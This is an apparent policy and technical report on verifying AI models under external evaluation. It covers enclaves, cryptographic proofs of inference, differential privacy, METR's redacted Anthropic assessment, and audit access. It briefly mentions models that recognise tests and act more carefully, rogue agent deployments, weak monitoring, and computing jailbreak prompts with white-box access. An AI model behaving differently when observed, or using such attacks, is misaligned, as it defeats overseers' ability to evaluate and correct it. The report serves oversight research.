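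If the developer hosts the server, a physical attack by the host does not threaten the weights, because the developer already has them. The risk falls on the evaluator, since the developer could read the secret questions, or forge an attestation and report results from a better-behaved model. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, ran the data centre and provided the service that verified the attestation, so AVERI's protection depended partly on Google's honesty. AVERI's decision to go ahead seems sensible, because Google had little to gain from stealing a set of prompts and a great deal to lose if anyone found out, but an institute with classified questions about biological weapons might decide differently.

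An enclave on the developer's own premises therefore does little to protect the weights from the researcher. Running only approved code and limiting what leaves the server protect them, and both measures also work on an ordinary server. A university group that wants to study a model's internal activity with published methods doesn't need to keep its questions secret. The developer could run the group's code on its own machines now, so it can't justify refusing because enclave technology is unfinished. The researchers would lose the proof that their code had run on the right model, but many would accept that to get access.

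If the evaluator hosts the server, the developer risks having its model's weights stolen. That is a much larger risk than a leak of the test questions, because an institute can write new questions, at some expense, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights. TEE.fail gives a developer good grounds for refusing to send its best model to an enclave at a university, even if the researchers mean well.

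A cloud company could host the test instead, with both sides relying on its security. Many developers already run their models in rented data centres, so this would not be a large step for them. Evaluators may be more reluctant, because large cloud companies often invest in AI developers or build competing models themselves.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* suggests a neutral intermediary that would see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know, but says developers would probably resist giving up that much control. Having the intermediary host an enclave at a neutral site might be easier to accept, because it would not need to see the weights or the questions, only to make sure that nobody opened the machine. Speakers at the AViD workshop proposed enclosures and sensors that would prevent tampering or at least record it. The workshop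 summary says that signed reports from a data centre under an adversary's control would probably not be enough against a hostile state.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. This makes the score more trustworthy, because someone faking it would have to break every type of enclave. The weights and the questions are less safe, though, because each type holds a copy of them and an attacker needs to break only one.

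### Which requests an enclave can satisfy now

An evaluator can already put secret questions to a model that fits on one server. Google has allowed this with a small commercial model, and the speed tests suggest that a model a hundred times the size of the Cambridge team's Llama would run almost as fast inside an enclave as outside. A developer's main remaining reason to refuse such a test would be the cost of lawyers and code review.

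Pour Demain showed with GLM-5.1 that researchers can study a model's internal activity on the same hardware. But GLM-5.1 is an open model, and no developer appears to have tried this with weights it wanted to keep secret. The enclave would also have to limit which recordings of internal activity leave it, and Pour Demain's design includes controls for this. A developer could fairly ask to begin with narrow results, such as whether a deception detector was triggered, before letting researchers take recordings away.

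Nobody has shown that an enclave test works for a model spread over many servers. That is a reason for a developer not to send such a model elsewhere, but it doesn't justify refusing a test on the developer's own cluster if the evaluator is willing to rely on a contract to keep its questions private.

A convincing demonstration would use a developer's best current model, running on several servers at a site the developer does not control. The evaluator would ask secret questions and also study the model's internal activity. Outsiders could rebuild the software from its source, and someone other than the developer or the host would verify the attestation. Before any real weights arrived, an independent team would spend a few months trying to break in, with physical access to the servers and a budget well above $1,000, and would publish what it extracted.

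## Whether cryptography can prove facts about a hidden model

An evaluator who tests a model over the internet cannot see which model produced the answers. The company could give the evaluator a cautious model and sell customers one that refuses fewer requests, so the evaluator's findings would not describe the model customers use. A signed report from a secure enclave can rule this out, but only if the evaluator trusts the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the server. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would remove the need to trust either.

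### Testing one model and selling another

According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, companies have a commercial reason to swap models, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit. A swap can also be innocent, since a company may keep changing a model after the evaluators have finished. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds two cases the developer may not know about. A routing service, which passes customers' questions on to various models, may secretly use a cheaper one, or an attacker may tamper with the answers before they reach the customer. *NANOZK*, a paper about proofs of this kind, mentions subtler substitutions. A provider can store each weight with much less precision, which saves memory but may make the model worse, or it can reuse a saved answer.

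Researchers can check whether a company has swapped its model by putting the same questions to the public product later and comparing the answers, but a mismatch doesn't prove that it has. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so its answers vary anyway. Users can often make it pick the most probable token every time, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the same model behind an API can still give different answers to the same question.

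*Ensuring mutual privacy* suggests protecting a company's secrets by giving each version of its model an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about the model's design. But evaluators would have to take the company's word that the number belongs to the model they tested.

### Commit, prove, check

Cryptography can tie such a label to the weights themselves. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, released in November 2026, works roughly like this:

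1. The company computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it. This is its commitment, because it cannot later find different weights that match the fingerprint.
2. The evaluator asks a question, and the company's model answers it in the usual way.
3. The company repeats the calculation on a separate machine and records every step. From this record it produces a proof that the committed weights lead from that question to that answer.
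4. The evaluator runs a checking program on the fingerprint, the question, the answer and the proof. The program accepts the proof or rejects it.

If customers later check their own answers against the same fingerprint, they know they are using the model that the evaluator tested.

It may seem impossible to check a long calculation without repeating it, but there is an old trick for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of a language model's work. Suppose a company says that A times B equals C, where each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. Working this out directly takes about *n*³ multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of *n* numbers, *r*, and test whether

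A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, which for *n* = 5,000 is 75 million instead of 125 billion. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the company could not have known which *r* the checker would pick.

In this example the checker can see the tables, but an evaluator must not see the weights. The company therefore encodes the weights and the record of its calculation so that any error spreads across many entries. It commits to the encoded version and reveals a few entries at random positions, masked so that they disclose nothing about the weights. The positions come from a hash of the commitment, so the company can't choose them and the evaluator doesn't have to be online to request them. Anthropic says this use of hash functions should also withstand attacks by quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

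Because a proof like this ties each answer to its question, it would also expose the swapped responses that Goyal and colleagues found hard to catch without access to a model's internals.

### From 90 hours for a word to a minute for a page

Researchers first produced such proofs for simple models, such as decision trees, and then for image classifiers. Language models were much harder. An early proof of a single word from a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 90 hours. Later proofs covered models with up to 13 billion parameters and took 1 to 15 minutes. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, set out to build a more efficient system because they thought providers might secretly use smaller models to save money. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, still considered full proofs prohibitively demanding to produce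 and proposed a lighter kind.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Sun Xiaowen (2026), writing about the technical report for the Chinese technology site Zhidx, compares the result with VerInf, an earlier open-source system that had produced a proof for the same model. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove a calculation on 1,000 tokens, and its 93.6-gigabyte proof took 17.7 hours to check. FlashProve took about 58 seconds for one request of 1,024 tokens, and its proof was about 19 megabytes. The speeds are not directly comparable, because VerInf ran on a much less powerful machine and the two tests were set up differently. But FlashProve's proof was about 5,000 times smaller, which is a real advance because evaluators have to download and check it.

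FlashProve's speed rose to about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip when it handled 24 requests at a time. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor without a GPU. The company spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment before producing any proofs, and that commitment covers some 16 million requests.

Much of this speed comes from Maverick's design. In some of its layers, the model runs one of 128 small networks, known as experts, alongside one that it always runs. It therefore uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and FlashProve has to prove only their part of the calculation. The proof also confirms that the model used the right expert, without revealing which one. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would presumably take much longer to prove.

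In August 2026 a company called Attestable announced another fast system, with a speed of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The system could handle about 16,000 tokens at a time, far more than FlashProve, but outsiders could not rerun its tests. They can try to reproduce Anthropic's figures for FlashProve because its code is public.

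### What it would cost to prove 1,000 test answers

Suppose an evaluator wants proofs for 1,000 test questions, each of which takes up the full 1,024 tokens:

- Producing the proofs: 1,024,000 tokens ÷ 110 per second ≈ 9,300 seconds, or 2.6 hours on one chip
- Downloading them: 1,000 × 19 megabytes = 19 gigabytes
- Checking them one after another: 1,000 × 17 seconds = 17,000 seconds, or 4.7 hours

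But the 1,024 tokens and the speed of 110 tokens a second both include the question as well as the answer. In Anthropic's main test, each proof covered only the first token of the answer. That is enough for a multiple-choice exam with one-letter answers, but it would be nearly useless for a longer reply, because a cheat could produce the first token with the right model and the rest with another.

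Proofs can cover the whole answer. Sun reports that producing the proofs took no measurably longer when the team checked every token of the reply. FlashProve then covered 39.1 answer tokens a second. Since it was still processing about 110 tokens a second in total, answers must have made up about 36% of the text, or roughly 360 tokens per request. The 2.6 hours would therefore be enough for 1,000 requests, each with a question of about 660 tokens and an answer of about 360. If the proofs stay about the same size, the other two figures do not change.

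The evaluator could also save most of the 4.7 hours by checking 24 proofs at once, one per processor thread. Checking a proof takes only about 21 seconds on one thread, compared with 17 seconds on 24. A machine with enough memory would finish all 1,000 proofs in about 15 minutes.

Producing a proof takes between 70 and 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. A normal run through these 1,000 requests would take about two minutes of GPU time, so proving them would take about 2.6 GPU-hours. A company that spends months training a model can't reasonably refuse to do that for an audit, but it would have good reason not to do it for every answer it gives to every customer.

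A regulator wouldn't need proof of every answer. Suppose a company secretly uses a different model for 1% of its answers, and the regulator picks 300 past answers at random and demands proofs. The chance that all 300 came from the right model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the regulator would catch the company about 19 times out of 20. The check would take about 47 minutes of chip time. For this to work, the company must keep a record of its answers that it can't alter afterwards, and honest answers must reliably pass the check.

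### Why honest answers might fail

FlashProve cannot yet guarantee the second condition. Anthropic used a compressed version of Maverick, with each weight stored in four bits, and converted it to whole-number arithmetic. Companies usually run models with floating-point arithmetic, where small rounding differences can change which token ranks highest. A genuine answer from the floating-point version might therefore fail a check against the whole-number version. A company could avoid this by running the whole-number version for customers as well, if it works well enough.

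The randomness in chatbots' answers causes another problem. In the main test, a proof confirmed that the model had given the chosen token the highest score. Most chatbots sometimes choose a lower-scoring token at random, so a proof for one of them would also have to show that the company had made that choice fairly. Otherwise the company could keep picking until it got an answer it liked.

For now, FlashProve suits short exam questions, but its limit of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, rules out many of the tests that matter most for frontier models. An AI agent that tries to break into a computer network or sabotage a training run can produce hundreds of pages of text. Anthropic itself calls FlashProve "intermediate progress" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

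The proofs also arrive after the answers. The delay hardly matters to an evaluator, who can wait a few hours, but it matters more to a company worried about hackers, because a user may act on a false answer before the proof fails.

### What a developer would still give away

The proof hides the weights, the intermediate results and the model's choice of experts, but not the architecture, because the proof can only be checked against a specified calculation. A developer with a secret architecture could therefore still refuse access on grounds of intellectual property, as it could have after the GPT-2 trial, which also exposed the architecture.

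Hidden instructions create a similar problem. Companies often add text before a user's message, for example to set the chatbot's tone. The checker needs the whole input, so customers could not check an answer unless the company showed them this text.

Developers also have to trust the software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the method accepts only true statements and leaks nothing about the weights. But *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team does not guarantee that its paper, Lean version and running code match. One of the two checking programs is written in Lean, and it gave the same result as the faster one on every test proof. The program that produces the proofs has no such check, so people have to review it by hand.

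These gaps create different risks for the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator could accept a false proof if the checking program has a mistake, and the developer could leak information about the weights if the program that produces proofs has one. The developer currently has the weaker guarantee, so a cautious company would want an independent review before using FlashProve on its best model. That is a reason to wait a few months, but not to refuse permanently.

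### Computing on encrypted data

FlashProve hides a developer's weights from the evaluator, but not the evaluator's questions from the developer. An institute with secret questions about biological weapons would need additional protection. Besides enclaves, two techniques let a computer work on data it cannot read.

With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts the questions, and the company runs its model on the encrypted text. The encryption preserves arithmetic, so adding or multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum or product. The company sends back an encrypted answer that only the evaluator can read. The weights stay with the company, which never learns the questions.

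Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into pieces that look random but add up to the original. A weight of 12 might become 45 on one computer and −33 on another. To multiply the weight by 3, each computer multiplies its own piece by 3, and the results, 135 and −99, add up to 36. Neither piece alone reveals the weight. This method can keep both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions secret, as long as the computers' owners do not combine the pieces.

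Both techniques are much slower than ordinary computing. In homomorphic encryption, an encrypted number is far larger than the original, and every multiplication adds noise that the computer must keep reducing before it swamps the result. In multi-party computation, multiplying by a known number such as 3 is easy, but the computers have to exchange messages whenever they multiply one secret by another. For every token, a language model performs billions of multiplications between its weights and numbers derived from the question. Steps other than addition and multiplication, such as turning scores into probabilities, are also difficult with both techniques.

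An enclave can hide both the weights and the questions while slowing the model by a few per cent, if the model fits on one server. The main reason to accept the far greater delay of cryptography would be that neither side trusts the hardware. Two rival governments might not, but a university group that wants to ask a company's model some questions rarely has so much to hide.

Hiding the questions from the company also doesn't show which model answered them, because the company could run a cheaper model on encrypted text just as easily as on plain text. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, argue that hiding the data can still reduce the computation needed to verify the answers. Hiding the questions helps because a company that can't read them can't tell which ones are checks.

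*AViD Workshop 2026* discusses another approach, in which an evaluator could ask a third party to rerun some of the questions and compare the answers. This needs no advanced mathematics, but the third party needs the model's weights, so the developer again has to worry about theft.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of this kind shows which weights produced an answer, but it does not show that the model is safe or that it behaves the same way with customers as with evaluators. If a model recognises that it is being tested and acts more carefully, every proof will still pass because the weights are the same in both cases.

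The proof also doesn't show how good the test was. Sun describes one use that Anthropic has in mind, in which a company about to release a piece of software could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security flaws in it and found none. This would be useful evidence of effort. But a company that wanted a clean result could give the model vague instructions, and the proof would be just as valid. Readers would need to see the instructions to judge the result.

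A fingerprint of the finished weights also can't show how the company made them, including whether the training data contained stolen books or instructions for making weapons, or whether someone planted a hidden flaw. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computing power used in training. Many developers now treat that amount as a trade secret, and such a proof might let them verify it without revealing their methods.

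Some proposals for slowing AI development would let companies use certain chips to serve customers but not to train stronger models. A company could use FlashProve to show that its chips had produced particular answers. But as Sun points out, the company could be training another model at the same time, so an inspector would still have to find out what its other chips were doing.

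## Whether findings can be shared without giving secrets away

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can hide a model's weights during a test, but the researcher usually wants to publish the result. If the result is about the developer's users, statistical methods can remove most of the private information while keeping most of what is useful. No comparable method exists for results about the developer itself, so the researcher and developer have to negotiate over what to leave out.

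### Hiding one person in a count

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006 by comparing two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In other words, one person's data can make any given answer at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. At ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee has told a chatbot about an illness. Any answer the chatbot company publishes could reasonably raise that estimate to 62% at most.

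The company gets this protection by adding random noise to each answer. For a count, the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The distribution's scale is the most that one person's data could change the count, divided by ε.

Suppose a researcher asks how many conversations a safety filter flagged last month, and ε is 0.5. If each user can add at most one conversation to the count, the scale of the noise is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The noise will be smaller than 6 in either direction 19 times out of 20, so a true count of 1,000 would normally produce an answer between 994 and 1,006. If each user can add up to twenty conversations, the scale is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40, and the range widens to between 880 and 1,120. Either answer would be accurate enough for most research.

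The added noise does hide small counts, as intended. If only one user in a village asked about HIV treatment, the published figure might be 3 or −1, and nobody could tell from it whether the true number was 1 or 0.

If a company limits what each user adds by counting only one conversation per user, though, it will miss nearly everything from someone with a hundred flagged conversations, who may be the kind of user a safety researcher is worried about. Protection also weakens with every question answered. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 5, which gives hardly any protection, because e^5 is about 148. LinkedIn and Dailymotion therefore capped how much all the answers together could reveal.

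Anthropic already publishes statistics about its users' conversations, using a different method. In December 2024 it described a system called Clio, in which Claude summarises each conversation and the software groups similar summaries. Claude then describes each group, leaving out personal details. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions before an analyst sees them. Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations and found that programming was the most common use.

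Clio has no mathematical limit on what it can reveal, so users' privacy depends on Claude spotting private details and on the minimum group size. Still, Clio undermines any claim that privacy prevents a chatbot company from publishing general usage trends. Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six developers they studied shared such trends in 2024.

### When the total is the secret

Differential privacy protects individuals while letting the total through. But a company's secret is often the total.

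Suppose a regulator wants to know how much faster a company's models are improving than before, and everyone agrees that the answer is between 1 and 3 times. The dataset contains only one company, so changing that company's data could move the answer by as much as 2. At ε = 0.5, the noise added for privacy would need a scale of 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, and errors of up to 12 would be normal. The company could follow the method correctly and still report a rate of improvement −6 times the old one, far outside the agreed range.

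Averaging across several companies doesn't help much. With five companies, each could move the average by only 0.4, so the scale of the noise would fall to 0.8. But errors of up to 2.4 in either direction would still be normal, and the whole range is only 2 wide. More companies would reduce the noise further, but there are few frontier developers.

A better method of adding noise would not solve this, because the number the researchers want to report is the one the company wants to keep secret. The company can instead publish something less informative, such as a ratio without the underlying figures, or a yes-or-no answer. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much information readers lose when a company does this.

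### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of models, mostly for analysing the data.

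METR learned about Anthropic's unreleased models mainly from the company's records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access, which covers interviews and internal data, such as benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says more loosely that METR did not have unrestricted access to them. If Brinsa is right, METR was relying on scores that Anthropic had measured.

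These records were still valuable because they gave the date on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let METR put models the company never released on the same timeline as those it did. Mowshowitz points out that including the internal models rules out the claim that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that claim.

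Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

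The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this was either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy to tell the best models apart.

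METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

### What readers have to take on trust

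METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed what was missing in a table, although it says that some of the redactions were hard to describe without giving away what they hid. The three most important findings lost different amounts of support:

| METR's finding | What the public can see | What Anthropic removed |
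|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration | Remarks from staff, and informal polls | METR's main reasons |
| Nothing obvious will stop progress from accelerating further | Little beyond the conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks, and details of forecasts |

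The second row relies on *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, so she had to rely on the public report and guess at what was redacted.

The public evidence on the second finding is thin. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In Slack polls answered with emoji, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run them.

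Outsiders have already begun to disagree about this finding. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them, and some of the credit belongs to that purchase. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

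software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI does the equivalent of quadrupling the number of researchers. If the company's research compute stayed the same, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast, because 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1. If the company quadrupled its research compute as well, progress would be 4 times as fast, but part of that increase would come from the added compute.

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but that does not answer this objection, because experiments use compute too. METR may have considered the point and had good evidence against it. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, whereas the company's records would show what it did. But someone who can't see METR's reasons can't tell which of them is right.

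Small differences in the starting figure can lead to very different forecasts for the next year. Cotra uses a simple model in which the speed-up in researchers' work is roughly the square of the speed-up in software progress. For software progress to double, the work would have to go 4 times as fast, and for it to triple, 9 times. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra settles on about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

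METR says that much of the redacted evidence could reasonably support more than one interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers must trust METR's judgement in interpreting the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

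Ties to the company matter more for the same reason. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither disclosure is evidence that METR softened its findings, which were alarming.

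### Is the reason for the redactions a good one?

Anthropic says it redacted information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on those grounds but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

The reason is partly safety. Dario Amodei has called for companies to slow down, and it would be odd to do that while publishing an account of what holds back research at Anthropic and how the company gets round it, because the account would be advice on how to speed up.

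The reason applies better to some of the missing material than to the rest. A competitor would probably have less use for a bare estimate of algorithmic progress, which would show how fast Anthropic is improving but not which methods it is using. A rival that saw a surprisingly high figure might still decide to spend more on an approach. Outsiders cannot see the figures, so they cannot say how much harm publishing them would do.

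Redaction did not spare Anthropic an embarrassing headline, which counts in the company's favour. But halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check by METR of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public lost the finding as well as the evidence.

### The public version and the private version

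Anthropic's risk report shows how a true but vague statement can mislead. The report was published on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

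The number matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. According to Cotra, one threshold in the policy applies when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A company at 1.2 and a company at 1.97 could both truthfully say they were below 2, but the second is about to cross the threshold, and its estimate is uncertain enough that it may already have done so.

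Any scheme that protects secrets by answering only yes or no gives away very little, but when a result is near a threshold, it also leaves out what the reader most needs to know, which is how close the result is. A company could release the answer with a rough margin, such as "within 10% of the threshold", while revealing little more about its secrets.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic said it might meet this threshold imminently.

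Private evidence also changed METR's view of another part of the same risk report, on the danger that models might pursue aims of their own. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, with Anthropic's rating of that risk as low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version might have accepted the rating but relied too much on the safeguards, and so been too confident about the next, more capable model.

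More evidence can support a company's claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR would probably have rejected the claim that the risk was very low if it had relied on the original report alone. It accepted the claim because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a small survey, and a reader who sees only the summary can't notice the mistake.

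### A committee asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) says that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to provide it or justify each redaction.

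Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline (White, 2026). White gave one reason for all the redactions, that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious, and accepted that withholding the evidence makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

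Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but said that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, the new deadline had not yet passed.

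The second letter separates the claim that the evidence should not be published from the claim that the committee should not see it. The first exchange had treated them as one. Anthropic's stated reason supports the first claim, because rivals read published reports. It supports the second only if the committee would leak the evidence or someone would steal it. Anthropic has already let METR's staff study this material under a confidentiality agreement, so it can't object to every outside reader and would have to explain why a committee of MPs is riskier.

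Anthropic might be able to justify trusting METR with secrets but not MPs. METR's staff work under a contract and know how to handle a frontier developer's secrets, whereas MPs have political reasons to quote what they read. Parliamentary privilege would probably prevent Anthropic from suing over a leak. Other countries' parliaments might also ask for copies, and every copy gives thieves another target. Mowshowitz already supports a suggestion that the US Congress should subpoena the company.

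Most of these worries are about how the committee would handle the report, and conditions on access could address them. For example, Anthropic could bring a single paper copy to a room in Westminster, where a few members and a technical adviser could read it but not take notes away. If the company rejected an offer like that, fear of rivals would no longer convincingly explain its refusal.

Confidential readers, unlike the public, could also compare the two versions and say whether the redactions were fair. If the committee reported that Anthropic had removed only methods that a rival could copy, people would have more reason to believe the company. If it found that Anthropic had removed passages that were merely embarrassing, it could say so without revealing their contents, and Anthropic would have to defend the redactions.

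### The case for showing everyone the evidence

A confidential copy would not satisfy those who think outside scientists should be able to check the evidence. Cotra (2026) made the case for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in September, about six weeks before METR's assessment appeared. Cotra argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about it are too vague to verify. Cotra thinks the greatest need is for more concrete evidence, and that evaluators should publish as much of theirs as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could form their own view on the difficult questions of interpretation.

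Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy the good ones. They rarely share these details privately because doing so with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about safety standards. And the public could tell good evaluators from lenient ones by seeing how they reached their conclusions.

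A confidential copy for Parliament would provide some of the third benefit and very little of the other two. A technical adviser could judge whether METR had reasoned well, but Google's engineers and Tadepalli would learn nothing.

Cotra concedes that intellectual property and limited time make complete openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, which Cotra worked on, explained its methods in an appendix but did not include the prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as the people who wrote it. By METR's own account, the November assessment falls far short of that standard.

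Cotra and Anthropic agree that competitors will learn from whatever METR publishes, but Cotra considers this a benefit and Anthropic a harm. They can both be right, because competitors could use a description of how to monitor AI agents to improve safety, but could use a description of how to train models faster to speed up their own development. This difference may be why redactions mattered less in METR's earlier study of AI agents at four companies, in which METR examined whether the agents could start a rogue deployment. METR said then that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that evaluators can publish more about how a company supervises its models than about how it builds them.

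Findings about research acceleration are difficult to share without giving secrets away. How quickly AI is improving AI may be among the most important facts for anyone trying to judge the danger, but the evidence is largely details about how a company builds its models.

Publishing the redacted material later could help with part of this problem. Research methods lose their value as rivals discover them independently, so Anthropic could agree to lift each redaction on a fixed date unless it could show that the secret still mattered. Historians and scientists could eventually check METR's work. Regulators would gain less because, if METR's estimate is right, a report published a year late would miss as much progress as the company used to make in two years.

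## Whether approved questions are enough, and who may ask them

Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish after its study. Software like PySyft also gives the developer control before a study begins, because the researcher's code can't run until the developer approves it. This suits some kinds of research much better than others, and it lets a company choose which questions outsiders may ask about it.

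### The 2024 argument over black-box access

In early 2024, outside auditors of leading models mostly sent prompts and read answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this black-box access was not enough. A black-box auditor can show that a fault exists by triggering it, but cannot show that a fault is absent. The auditor also cannot study a model separately from the filters around it, so a dangerous model behind a good filter may look safe.

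With white-box access, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a harmful answer. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this calculation on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the two closed models.

Casper and colleagues also gave the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If no classifier could use that activity to tell the two groups apart, the model would be very unlikely to treat them differently.

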